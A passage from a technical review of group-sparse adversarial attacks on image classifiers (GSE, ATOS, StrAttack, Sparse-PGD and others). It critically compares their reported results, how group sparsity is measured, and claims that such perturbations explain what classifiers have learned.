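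Sadiku and colleagues describe the first phase as a heuristic, so it is not guaranteed to find the best region. Running it longer does produce more compact changes. When they increased it from 10 to 100 iterations on an ImageNet network, the average number of separate regions fell from 16.3 to 4.4, while the number of changed pixels stayed between about 1,260 and 1,560.

### Counting pixels, clusters and blocks

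When an attack has no predefined groups, researchers need another way to measure how grouped its changes are. Sadiku and colleagues use two counts. The number of clusters is the number of connected regions of changed pixels. The number of blocks is the number of square windows, including overlapping ones, that contain at least one changed pixel. The table gives both counts for 64 changed pixels in a 224 × 224 image, using 8 × 8 windows. For comparison, it also counts tiles, which are windows that don't overlap.

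| Arrangement of the 64 pixels | Clusters | Tiles | Overlapping blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8 × 8 square in the middle | 1 | 1 to 4 | 225 |
| The same square in a corner | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Isolated pixels, at least 8 apart and away from the edges | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |

Counting overlapping blocks gives a result that doesn't depend on where tile boundaries fall, and it clearly separates compact changes from scattered ones. But it favours changes at the edge of the image, because fewer blocks contain them. The number of clusters is a poor measure on its own, since a perturbation that covers the whole image forms just one cluster.

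### GSE's results

The next table shows the main comparisons with StrAttack and FWnucl. In the first three tests, the attacks are targeted at chosen wrong labels. The figures for these tests are averages over nine labels per image on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The last test uses a ResNet-50 trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 3. All figures except the success rate include only successful attacks.

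| Network | Attack | Success | Pixels | Clusters | Blocks | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | GSE | 100% | 86 | 1.8 | 262 | 1.13 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 231 | 10.1 | 534 | 1.86 |
| | FWnucl | 85.8% | 373 | 2.5 | 564 | 2.54 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | GSE | 100% | 12,014 | 14.6 | 16,724 | 2.93 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 15,071 | 18.0 | 20,921 | 3.97 |
| | FWnucl | 7.3% | 19,356 | 7.6 | 26,591 | 3.17 |
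| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | GSE | 100% | 2,667 | 7.7 | 4,571 | 2.87 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 8,729 | 17.2 | 13,349 | 3.50 |
| | FWnucl | 11.2% | 6,002 | 9.7 | 7,427 | 3.51 |
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | GSE | 98.5% | 14,246 | 9.2 | 20,990 | 13.9 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 16,163 | 13.5 | 22,097 | 13.2 |
| | FWnucl | 35.1% | 26,542 | 8.8 | 25,956 | 15.6 |

GSE changed the fewest pixels and touched the fewest blocks in every test. But the paper's reported gains in group sparsity, 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet, use different baselines. The CIFAR-10 figure compares GSE with StrAttack (262 blocks against 534). The ImageNet figure matches only the comparison with FWnucl on ViT-B/16 (4,571 against 7,427), where FWnucl succeeded in 11.2% of attempts. FWnucl's average covers only that small and probably easy subset of the attacks, while GSE's covers all of them. Against StrAttack, which always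 succeeded, GSE's gain is 66% on ViT-B/16 but only 20% on the ResNet-50.

The paper's untargeted gains also aren't directly comparable, because they use different baselines. It reports a 70.2% gain over FWnucl on CIFAR-10 and a 70.7% gain over StrAttack on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain over StrAttack is 59%.

StrAttack may also have underperformed in these tests. Its perturbations for CIFAR-10 had an average ℓ2 length of 1.86, compared with 0.35 in its inventors' tests. The tests used different networks, but that may not fully explain a fivefold gap. Sadiku and colleagues tuned GSE by searching for the settings that changed the fewest pixels and clusters at 100% success, but ran StrAttack with its recommended settings.

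Nor are GSE's changes always sparse in an absolute sense. Reaching a chosen label on the ordinary ResNet-50 took 13.4% of the pixels on average. Untargeted attacks on the same network needed far fewer, 1,629 pixels, or 1.8% by the same measure. (The paper gives 0.5%, which doesn't fit its own count.)

GSE also beat the homotopy attack and SAPF in a smaller test on 100 CIFAR-10 images. In untargeted attacks, it changed pixels in 180 blocks, compared with 256 for the homotopy attack and 324 for SAPF. Sadiku and colleagues say the older attacks were only slightly better in ℓ2 norm, but SAPF's was 0.41, little more than half of GSE's 0.76. GSE has to make larger changes because it concentrates them in a smaller area.

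GSE's clearest advantage is speed. When the attacks processed images in batches of 100, GSE took 0.13 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in untargeted attacks, StrAttack 0.97 and FWnucl 0.25. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the times were 3.2 seconds for GSE, 15.2 for StrAttack and 9.9 for FWnucl. Across all the timed tests, GSE was three to eight times as fast as StrAttack, because StrAttack computes the length of every group at every iteration, whereas GSE spends most of its iterations on plain gradient steps.

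Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 much harder to fool, despite GSE's 98.5% success rate on the robust version and Sadiku and colleagues' statement that robust models struggle against GSE. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 13.9, more than four times the radius used in training and more than four times what GSE needed for targeted attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50. GSE's lead over StrAttack also nearly disappeared on the robust network, with 5% fewer blocks and slightly longer perturbations.

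### ATOS: a smooth count of overlapping groups

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) returned to predefined groups in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, but let the groups overlap so much that the changes can occur almost anywhere. Their attack, ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), minimises the cross-entropy for the target label plus two penalties, one for the number of changed groups and one for the largest change.

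The group penalty is a smooth approximation of a count, the overlapping smoothed ℓ0 function. Each group G contributes

1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂² / (2σ²))

An unchanged group adds nothing to the sum, and a group with changes much larger than σ adds almost 1. With σ = 0.1, a change of length 0.5 adds 1.00, one of length 0.1 adds 0.39, and one of length 0.01 adds 0.005. If σ falls to 0.01, the change of length 0.1 also adds 1.00 and the one of length 0.01 adds 0.39. The smaller σ is, the closer the sum comes to a true count of changed groups.

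σ-zero uses a similar function with a fixed σ, whereas ATOS starts with a wide σ and narrows it. While σ is large, the penalty behaves like a squared ℓ2 length and gives a useful gradient everywhere. ATOS runs 200 gradient steps, halves σ, continues from the current perturbation, and usually does this for ten values of σ. For windows 4 pixels wide, the recommended start is about 4.8, so σ ends at about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, the version that also limits the largest change narrows σ more slowly.

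The choice of groups determines the form of the attack:

- In the value-wise form, each colour value is its own group.
- In the pixel-wise form, a group is the three colour values of one pixel.
- In the group-wise form, a group is a square window with all its colour values. The windows are 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and start at every pixel. On ImageNet they are 16 × 16 and start at every second pixel.

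Overlapping windows make the changes cluster. With 4 × 4 windows starting at every pixel, a changed pixel lies in 16 of them. Changing the pixel next to it adds only 4 more windows, while changing a distant pixel adds another 16. In StrAttack, overlap made the changes less sparse because each window had its own copy of the perturbation, whereas ATOS has only one copy.

### A smooth stand-in for the largest change

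ATOS handles ℓ∞ in a similar way. To avoid the swings that Carlini and Wagner saw when they penalised only the largest change, Heshmati and colleagues use the gradient of a smooth function, which pushes on each value with the weight

exp(p|δᵢ|) / (exp(p|δ₁|) + … + exp(p|δₙ|)), with p = 10,000

For changes of 0.05, 0.0499 and 0.04, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and practically 0, so the two largest changes shrink together and the third is unaffected.

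Heshmati and colleagues present this as a way to control the size of the changes without setting a limit in advance. In their pixel-wise tests, however, the size varied more from image to image than under the other attacks. For fairness, they also added a fixed threshold at every iteration.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

ATOS comes with three theorems. The first shows that the group penalty is convex if σ is large enough compared with the largest change. The second gives a safe step size for smaller σ. This step size is proportional to σ², so ATOS multiplies the penalty by σ² to compensate. The third shows that if the objective meets a standard regularity condition and the perturbations stay bounded, the perturbation converges to a critical point of the whole objective, where the gradient gives no direction of improvement.

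Heshmati and colleagues write that convexity ensures convergence to a global minimum. This holds only for the penalty alone, whose global minimum is no perturbation. The classifier's loss isn't convex, so the sum of the loss and the penalty may not be convex. The recommended starting σ is also too small for the theorem to apply to two-dimensional windows. With 4 × 4 windows and three colours, a value can share windows with up to 147 values, including itself. If changes can be as large as 1, the theorem would then require a σ of about 12 instead of the recommended 4.8.

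A critical point need not change the label or have the fewest groups. The theorem also covers a single fixed objective, while the attack changes σ as it runs and rounds the pixel values at the end. The proof checks the properties of the two penalties but not the matching properties of the classifier's loss. ATOS gets its 100% success rate more simply, by restarting with more weight on the classification loss whenever the final image doesn't have the target label.

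### ATOS on single values and pixels

The value-wise form changed an average of 691 values in 596 pixels to make a ResNet-152 give an ImageNet picture the label it had originally scored lowest. As intended, the pixel-wise form changed more values (1,160) but fewer pixels (396). PGD0 changed 2,496 pixels, and GSA, an earlier sparse attack by some of the same researchers, changed 1,338.

Heshmati and colleagues say that the pixel-wise form changes the fewest pixels in all but one case, but their results for a vision transformer, ViT-S/16, contradict this. In untargeted attacks, the pixel-wise form changed 211 pixels, compared with 170 for PGD0 and 142 for GSA. They also did not compare against σ-zero and Sparse-RS, which had beaten PGD0 in other tests, so their results don't show that ATOS is the best sparse attack.

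In the same tests, the group-wise form made more compact changes but altered 2.5 to 7 times as many pixels as the pixel-wise form. On the ResNet-152, targeting the least likely label required changing 1,957 pixels with groups and 396 without them.

### ATOS against GSE

The next table compares group-wise ATOS with GSE in the tests by Heshmati and colleagues. ATOS succeeded on every image. The blocks are 8 × 8 windows, one starting at each pixel.

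| Network and target | GSE success | GSE pixels | ATOS pixels | GSE blocks | ATOS blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 98.6% | 29 | 15 | 150 | 146 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10, least likely label | 98.7% | 75 | 52 | 267 | 259 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, any wrong label | 98.4% | 558 | 666 | 1,392 | 998 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, least likely label | 99.6% | 2,953 | 1,957 | 5,830 | 2,261 |
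| ViT-S/16, ImageNet, any wrong label | 100% | 374 | 860 | 1,107 | 860 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet, least likely label | 99.7% | 2,325 | 2,644 | 5,113 | 2,644 |

ATOS changed fewer blocks in all six tests but fewer pixels in only three, although Heshmati and colleagues describe it as better on pixels in most cases. On CIFAR-10, it changed only 3% fewer blocks.

Both ViT-S/16 rows list exactly as many blocks as pixels for ATOS, which is very unlikely. If all the changed pixels are at least seven pixels from the edge, they touch at least 63 more 8 × 8 blocks than there are changed pixels. The two counts can be equal for a single image, as for the square in the corner in the earlier table, but averages over 1,000 images should hardly ever match to the last digit. They also match in two results from the tests with a limit on the largest change, for ATOS (3,455 pixels and 3,455 blocks) and StrAttack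 (9,324 of each). A copying error seems the most likely cause, and someone needs to check these figures against the original data.

The error could affect the ranking. If 860 changed pixels formed one square away from the edges, they would touch about 1,320 blocks, more than GSE's 1,107. For the least likely label, the same estimate gives about 3,400 blocks, well below GSE's 5,113. The ResNet-152 results don't have this problem, and ATOS does better on blocks in both tests.

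The comparison also omits the size of the changes. GSE minimises the ℓ2 length of its changes, whereas this version of ATOS has no penalty on size, so its fewer blocks may contain much more conspicuous changes. When ATOS had to keep its changes small, it needed 1,249 pixels and 1,715 blocks for an untargeted attack on ViT-S/16, more than GSE used without such a limit. StrAttack needed far more than either, at 6,111 pixels and 9,581 blocks, and made larger changes than ATOS.

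GSE is faster than older attacks, but its speed relative to ATOS varies by dataset. ATOS was about five times faster than GSE on CIFAR-10 but 4% to 129% slower in all four ImageNet tests.

### Sparse-PGD with a chosen pattern

In the group version of Sparse-PGD, the user chooses the shape of the region and the attack chooses where to place it. Zhong and Liu define the shape with a small stencil of zeros and ones, which can be a row, a square, a star or a letter. A separate list of zeros and ones, v, marks at most ε positions for the stencil. The attack places the stencil at each marked position, counts overlapping pixels once, and multiplies the resulting mask by the colour changes. It scores and selects positions in the same way that the ungrouped version scores and selects single pixels. To update a position's score, it sums the gradient over the pixels the stencil would cover there.

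Zhong and Liu define the true number of groups as the smallest number of stencils that covers all the changed pixels. This is hard to compute when stencils can overlap, so the attack instead limits the number of stencils it places. In practice, for fewer than five 3 × 3 squares, the true number was on average over 95% of the number placed.

The table gives the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks under the combined attack, which also includes a version of Sparse-RS extended to patterns.

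| Network | Two 3 × 3 squares | One 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Trained against scattered pixels | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Trained against squares of this size | 72.3% | 55.9% |

Two 3 × 3 squares cover at most 18 pixels, less than 2% of the image. The network trained against scattered pixels kept 61.7% accuracy when the attack could change any 20 pixels, but only 46.7% against the two squares. The earlier attack could also have changed the pixels in any two such squares, so it must have missed many adversarial examples, and 61.7% overstates the network's robustness. An attack limited to squares has far fewer positions to try.

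A larger pattern can work with faint changes. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a 1,747-pixel pattern shaped like the letter "A" reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 83% to 2%, although no pixel value changed by more than 8/255. Under the same limit, a 208-pixel circle reduced accuracy to 44.2%.

### A generator trained for transfer

GSE's examples rarely fool other networks. Sadiku and colleagues made targeted examples for each of three ImageNet networks and tested them on the other two. Between 4% and 18% worked, and GSE had the lowest success rate of the three group attacks in four of the six pairings. FWnucl had the highest rate in five, even though it succeeded less often on the networks it attacked directly.

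In *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training*, Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) made transfer between networks their main goal. They reasoned that different networks rely on overlapping parts of an image, so changing those parts should fool more than one network. They trained a generator, a network that takes in an image and outputs both the colour changes and their positions, instead of optimising a perturbation for each image.

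During training, the method divides each image into equal squares, 8 pixels wide for a ResNet-50 and 13 for Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. It then goes through these steps:

1. Compute a class activation map, which estimates how much each area contributes to the classifier's score for a class.
2. Score every square by the ℓ2 length of the map inside it, and keep the k squares with the highest scores.
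3. Turn the generator's continuous position values into zeros and ones, allowing ones only in the chosen squares. Leave a random share of the values continuous, so that they still provide a gradient.
4. Update the generator to fool the classifier with fewer changed pixels, and to bring its continuous values closer to the zeros and ones.

Applying a strong penalty on the number of changed pixels from the start made the perturbations vanish. Ming and colleagues therefore train in two stages, first without the penalty and then with it.

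"Exact group sparsity" means that Ming and colleagues directly fix the number of squares the generator can use, instead of tuning a penalty. That number need not be small. The best setting for k was 0.6, presumably 60% of the squares, so any further sparsity had to come from the pixel penalty.

When no pixel value could change by more than 10 on the scale of 0 to 255, the examples generally transferred better than those from TSAA, an earlier generator without groups. The exception was on DenseNet-161, where TSAA's examples for the ResNet-50 worked better. The overall result is some evidence that grouping helps transfer, but the method also relies on class activation maps, so the gain can't be credited to grouping alone.

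### Where to spend a limited budget

An attack can also favour certain regions without excluding the rest. The method by Shirian and Vadaei, which beat similar attacks on ten robust networks under a shared budget, does this with a reward. It computes the gradient of the correct class's logit once, on the unaltered image, and turns it into an importance map M with an average of 1. During the attack it adds a reward proportional to

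(M₁ − 1)|δ₁| + … + (Mₙ − 1)|δₙ|

The attack rewards changes in places of above-average importance and penalizes changes elsewhere. It put 19% to 30% of its total change into the most important tenth of the image, compared with about 11% for the unguided attacks.

Controls show that the map's content explains only part of the gain. The table gives success rates for one robust network per dataset.

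| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Importance, shuffled at random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Importance, reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Importance | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A shuffled map is unrelated to the image, yet it produced 31% to 43% of the improvement. An uneven distribution can therefore help even when it isn't based on the image, perhaps because the unguided attacks spread their changes too thinly. It doesn't always help, since the reversed map raised the success rate on both CIFAR datasets but not on ImageNet. Group attacks may also succeed partly because their perturbations are concentrated, and not only because of the regions they choose. More concentration isn't always better, though, since success on CIFAR-10 peaked at 20.6% with a moderate reward for concentration and fell to 14.7% with a strong one.

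Shirian and Vadaei also report that ℓ1-APGD, adapted to the same limits, was stronger than their attack on all three networks where they compared the two. On an ImageNet transformer, it succeeded on 69% of images, compared with 36% for their attack. ℓ1-APGD already concentrates its changes and recomputes its gradients as it runs, while their attack uses a fixed importance map.

### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

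*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer attacks that change the whole image, but its argument about evaluation also applies to group attacks. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks at one ℓ∞ limit, such as 16/255, whereas Dai and colleagues varied the limit and compared attacks at equal success rates. With a single limit, stronger attacks look worse, which suggests that success and invisibility conflict. At 16/255, for example, PGD's images look cleaner than its rivals', but PGD succeeds in only 32% of cases. Stronger attacks reach 32% with a much smaller limit, and their images then look better than PGD's.

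Their own method, ST, adds a penalty on the largest change to an existing attack. ATOS smooths this penalty, but ST rewrites it exactly:

λ‖δ‖∞ = the maximum of δ · z over all z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ

For δ = (0.3, −0.1) and λ = 1, the best z is (1, 0), which gives 0.3. ST updates two variables, the perturbation (the "primal" variable) and z (the "dual" variable). At each step, it subtracts z from the original attack's direction, moves the perturbation in the resulting direction, and projects it back into the permitted ball. It then moves z towards the new perturbation and projects z onto its own ℓ1 ball. Both projections are easy to compute, and the original attack otherwise stays the same.

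Across seven attacks with a limit of 16/255, ST reduced the LPIPS distance from the original image by an average of 17%, and the success rate rose slightly for six of them. The largest change usually stayed at 16/255, but Dai and colleagues suggest that ST reduces the number of values that reach this limit, which would explain why the images look cleaner. The success rates are averages over eight networks, including the one used to make the examples, so they don't measure transfer alone.

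### Why the rankings shift

FWnucl's results show why group attacks should be compared at equal success rates. With its budget fixed at 5, it failed in more than 80% of the targeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks, and its averages exclude these failures. A fair test would raise the budget until FWnucl succeeded on as many images as GSE, or compare the attacks only on images where both succeeded.

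How the attacks rank also depends on the network. In untargeted attacks, GSE changed 65% fewer pixels than StrAttack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, but only 7% fewer on a WideResNet. In targeted attacks on the WideResNet, SAPF changed an average of 92 pixels and GSE 112, both with a success rate of 94.8%. StrAttack had a higher success rate, 98.8%.

"Worst case" has a different meaning in each paper. Sadiku and colleagues target all nine wrong labels on CIFAR-10, but only ten random ones on ImageNet, and report the result for the hardest. Heshmati and colleagues target only the label with the lowest predicted probability. That label isn't necessarily the hardest to reach, because the distance to a decision boundary depends on the gradient as well as the gap in scores. Changing the target can reverse a ranking. On the ResNet-152, GSE changed fewer pixels than ATOS when any wrong label counted as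 success, but more when the target was the least likely label.

Each way of counting groups also tends to favour attacks that optimise a similar quantity. ATOS penalises overlapping square windows, and Heshmati and colleagues score attacks by counting overlapping square windows of another size. Sadiku and colleagues tuned GSE for few pixels and few clusters, and the homotopy attack minimises the number of superpixels. An attack can therefore rank first by its own measure without producing the most compact changes by another.

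## 2018 to 2026: do sparse and grouped perturbations explain the classifier?

The inventors of group attacks promise more than compact changes. Xu and colleagues advertise "better interpretability" for StrAttack, and the E in GSE stands for "explainable". These words cover three different claims:

- The perturbation lies on the object. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the changes that turn "goose" into "sorrel" (a horse) fall on the goose's head.
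- The perturbation lies where the classifier is sensitive, so that changing those pixels has an unusually large effect on its scores.
- The perturbation shows what the classifier would need to see to decide otherwise. When StrAttack turned "ostrich" into "unicycle", Xu and colleagues thought the changed region matched the frame of a unicycle.

Each claim can be true without the others. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a perturbation can change pixels it is sensitive to without touching the boat. Random speckle on a goose's head is on the object but does not look like any part of a horse.

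### Saliency maps and activation maps

To test where a perturbation lies, researchers compare it with a map of the pixels that matter to the classifier. Xu and colleagues adapted the saliency map from the greedy attack of 2015, which adds up the derivatives of all the classes. With 1,000 classes this takes a lot of computation, so they kept only two. For pixel value i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target label's logit and bᵢ the derivative of the original label's logit. The adversarial saliency map is

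Mᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and Mᵢ = 0 otherwise

A value with a = 3 and b = −2 gets a 6, because raising it promotes the target and suppresses the original label. (The definition printed by Sadiku and colleagues requires only one of the two conditions, which would also reward values that raise both logits. They presumably meant both.)

The class activation map, from 2016, uses the network's last convolutional layer instead of its gradients. Each unit k in this layer has an activation fₖ at every position of a coarse grid, and the network averages these activations over the grid before computing the logits. If wₖ is the weight that connects unit k to a class, the map for that class at position (i, j) is

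w₁f₁(i, j) + w₂f₂(i, j) + …

If two units have weights of 2 and −1 and activations of 3 and 1 at some position, the map's value there is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The map's values sum to the class's logit, apart from a constant factor and offset, so the map shows how much each part of the image contributes to the logit. But the map is blurry, because a ResNet-50 reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

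### The interpretability score

Xu and colleagues turned the comparison into a number. They choose a threshold and mark every pixel value whose map value exceeds it. The interpretability score is the share of the perturbation's ℓ2 length that falls on marked values:

score = ‖B · δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

where B is 1 for marked values and 0 for the rest. Suppose the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0) and only the second value is marked. The marked part has a length of 0.4 and the whole has a length of 0.5, so the score is 0.8. The unmarked part would score 0.6 by the same formula, so the two shares add up to more than 1. Squaring them gives shares that do add up, 64% and 36%.

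With activation maps for the original label, StrAttack's average score over 500 ImageNet images was 0.77, and Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 0.65. These scores correspond to roughly 59% and 42% of the perturbation's squared magnitude. The gap was smaller with saliency maps. Xu and colleagues concede that the improvement doesn't look significant, but point out that StrAttack changes far fewer pixels.

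Later papers plot the score against the threshold. Sadiku and colleagues set thresholds from the 50th to the 90th percentile of the saliency map and tested targeted attacks on three networks. GSE scored highest throughout, most clearly at the high percentiles, and the group attacks scored higher than PGD0 and Sparse-RS, which scatter their changes. Heshmati and colleagues report that ATOS beats StrAttack when both are limited to small changes, and that the homotopy attack scores about as well as ATOS on CIFAR-10. *SAIF* (2022) also reports a better score than earlier attacks on a measure of interpretability. In each of these papers, the new attack matched or beat the attacks it was compared with.

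### What a perturbation scores by chance

A perturbation that changes every value equally scores the square root of the marked share of the image. If the map marks half the values, the score is √0.5, or 0.71, although the perturbation does not depend on the map. If the marked area is one solid region, a small block scores 1 inside it and 0 outside, so its average score over random positions is the marked share itself.

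| Marked share of the image | Even perturbation | Small block at random positions, average |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 perturbations cover nearly the whole image, so an evenly spread perturbation is the better comparison for them. It would also score 0.65 if the activation maps marked 42% of the image. StrAttack's changes are more concentrated and would score lower by chance, so its 0.77 may be better evidence of a real match with the maps than the 0.12 gap between the two attacks suggests. A fair baseline could be measured by moving each perturbation to a random place in the image or comparing it with the map of a different image.

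In Sadiku and colleagues' plots, the scores seem to stay below 0.8 even at the 50th percentile, where an evenly spread perturbation could score up to 0.71. At the 90th percentile, such a perturbation would score at most 0.32 by chance, so GSE's lead there is more informative.

The saliency map also ignores values that an attacker could usefully lower. A value with a = −3 and b = 2 gets a 0 because raising it would favor the original label, but lowering it helps the attacker exactly as much as raising the value with a = 3 and b = −2. An attacker who lowers the first value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 scores only 0.71, even though both changes help equally. The omission made sense for the greedy attack of 2015, which only brightened pixels. StrAttack, GSE and ATOS also darken them, so a middling score may be close to the best they can reach.

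### Agreement built into the saliency map

The attack and the saliency map use the same derivatives. An attack on the gap between the two logits changes each input value roughly in proportion to a − b, at least in its first steps. Where a = 3 and b = −2, this push is 5 and the map value is 6. Where a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the push is 1 and the map value is 0.25. If the map marks only the first input value, an ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier would score 0.98. It would score the same on an image of pure noise, because the score depends only on the classifier's weights. A high score therefore shows that the attack follows the gradient, as intended, but is little evidence of what the classifier has learned.

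The low scores are also hard to interpret. Sparse-RS chooses pixels by trying changes and keeping those that work, without using gradients. The map uses gradients at the unaltered image, and the tests behind GRS showed that gradients poorly predict the effect of large changes. If Sparse-RS changes a pixel that the map doesn't mark and the label changes, the map may be wrong.

Activation maps avoid most of this circularity because they don't use pixel gradients. But they are coarse, marking a broad area, usually around the main object.

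### Sanity checks for saliency maps

A map can also look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. In the first, they replace the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer downwards, and compare the maps before and after. In the second, they train a network on randomly shuffled labels and compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the network learned.

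The gradient of a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two of the methods that failed the test: guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarse activation map. An edge detector shows how a method can fail. It outlines the object coherently, but the outline has nothing to do with the classifier's decision, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes in applying the same test.

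According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested passed fully. For a handwritten 0, most methods gave very similar maps whether the network had been trained on real or random labels. Some numerical similarity measures did detect a difference that was hard to see, so the result depends partly on how one compares the maps.

Only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, a generalisation of the class activation map, passed. This lends some support to the interpretability score, whose maps are closely related to these. But passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that the marked pixels decide the label.

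*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images as well as the method. If a picture contains one prominent object, almost any map highlights it, even for a random network. The paper therefore uses pictures containing two things, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right item, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passes the modified test.

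The objection applies to perturbations too. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object near the centre, and an attack that only targeted busy, high-contrast areas would often hit that object. A useful control would be to attack a network with random weights and check whether the changes still concentrate on the object. Such a network can have adversarial examples even though it is untrained, as the 2026 theorem on convolutional networks proves for two classes.

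Xu and colleagues examined some pictures that contain both the original and the target object, such as a pug and a street sign. Their grouped perturbation weakened the most important region for "pug" and strengthened the one for "street sign". However, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had a similar effect in these pictures, so grouping the changes wasn't necessary to produce it.

### Obscuring noise and leading noise

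Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, make the same distinction for a sparse attack. They argue that dense perturbations change too many pixels to be interpretable, so they designed an attack that changes very few. In the results they identify two kinds of noise: "obscuring noise", which stops the classifier from recognising the true class, and "leading noise", which pushes it towards the target class.

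Distinguishing promotion from suppression is useful, but the existence of both effects is unsurprising, because a targeted attack can succeed only by raising the target label's logit, lowering the original label's, or both. Xu and colleagues had already separated promotion from suppression in their saliency maps, and *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) applied the idea to changes too faint to see. It would be more informative to know whether different pixels produce the two effects, and where those pixels are.

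Lin and colleagues used Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM to look for the two kinds of noise. Guided Grad-CAM failed the original sanity checks, so its images are weak evidence. A more direct method is to restore some of the changed pixels and recompute the logits. Suppose an attack lowers the true class from 5 to 3.5 and raises the target from 3 to 4. If restoring one group of pixels gives logits of 5 and 4, that group was obscuring the true class. If restoring another group gives 3.5 and 3, it was leading towards the target. The original label returns in both cases, so the logits are needed to distinguish the two kinds.

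### The duality between explanations and adversarial examples

Sadiku and colleagues also cite a mathematical link between attacks and explanations as background to their attack. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) define both in terms of logic. An explanation of a prediction is a set of feature values that guarantees it, whatever the other features are. A counterexample is a set of feature values that guarantees a different prediction. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. They prove that every explanation and every counterexample require different values for at least one feature. If some pair did not, a single input could satisfy both, and the classifier would have to give it two different labels.

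Their example is a set of rules that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table. There are two explanations for "yes":

- The restaurant has some customers, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price range, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

One counterexample is a wait of over 60 minutes, which contradicts both explanations. Another is a restaurant in the top price range that is either empty or full, rather than having "some" customers. The number of customers contradicts the first explanation, and the price contradicts the second. The complete list of counterexamples is enough to work out all the explanations, and vice versa. To get the nearest adversarial example, one takes the counterexample closest to the input and copies the remaining features from the input.

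These explanations apply to all inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes them from a later version for a single input, which is closer to an attack on one image. Take an image of three white pixels and a classifier that outputs "light" if pixel 1 and at least one of the other two are white. The explanations for this image are pixels 1 and 2, and pixels 1 and 3, because fixing either pair guarantees the label. An attacker can change the label by altering pixel 1 alone, or pixels 2 and 3 together. Each explanation shares a pixel with each of these sets of altered pixels. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) links the altered sets to ℓ0 attacks. An adversarial example exists within an ℓ0 distance of k if and only if changing some set of k features can alter the label. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) considers only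 inputs inside a perturbation ball, so an explanation there is a set of features that, once fixed, rules out any adversarial example in the ball.

The duality implies that if an attack succeeds, every explanation must include at least one of the pixels it changed. In the example, a one-pixel attack on pixel 1 proves that pixel 1 belongs to every explanation, but gives no information about pixels 2 and 3. An attack that changes all three pixels proves only that every explanation contains at least one of them, which is almost no information.

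This favours sparse attacks but not grouped ones. GSE's targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 changed about 12,000 pixels on average, so a typical attack shows only that every explanation contains at least one of those 12,000. Grouping weakens that conclusion if it requires changing more pixels, as it did for ATOS. The theorem also does not depend on whether the pixels lie on the object or form a recognisable shape.

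Sparse attacks can still help to compute explanations with a guarantee. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) does this for text classifiers:

1. Choose a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every successful attack found so far.
2. Ask a logic solver whether fixing these features guarantees the label.
3. If it does, the set is an explanation. If not, the solver has found a new counterexample.
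4. Run a batch of sparse attacks to find more counterexamples, and return to the first step.

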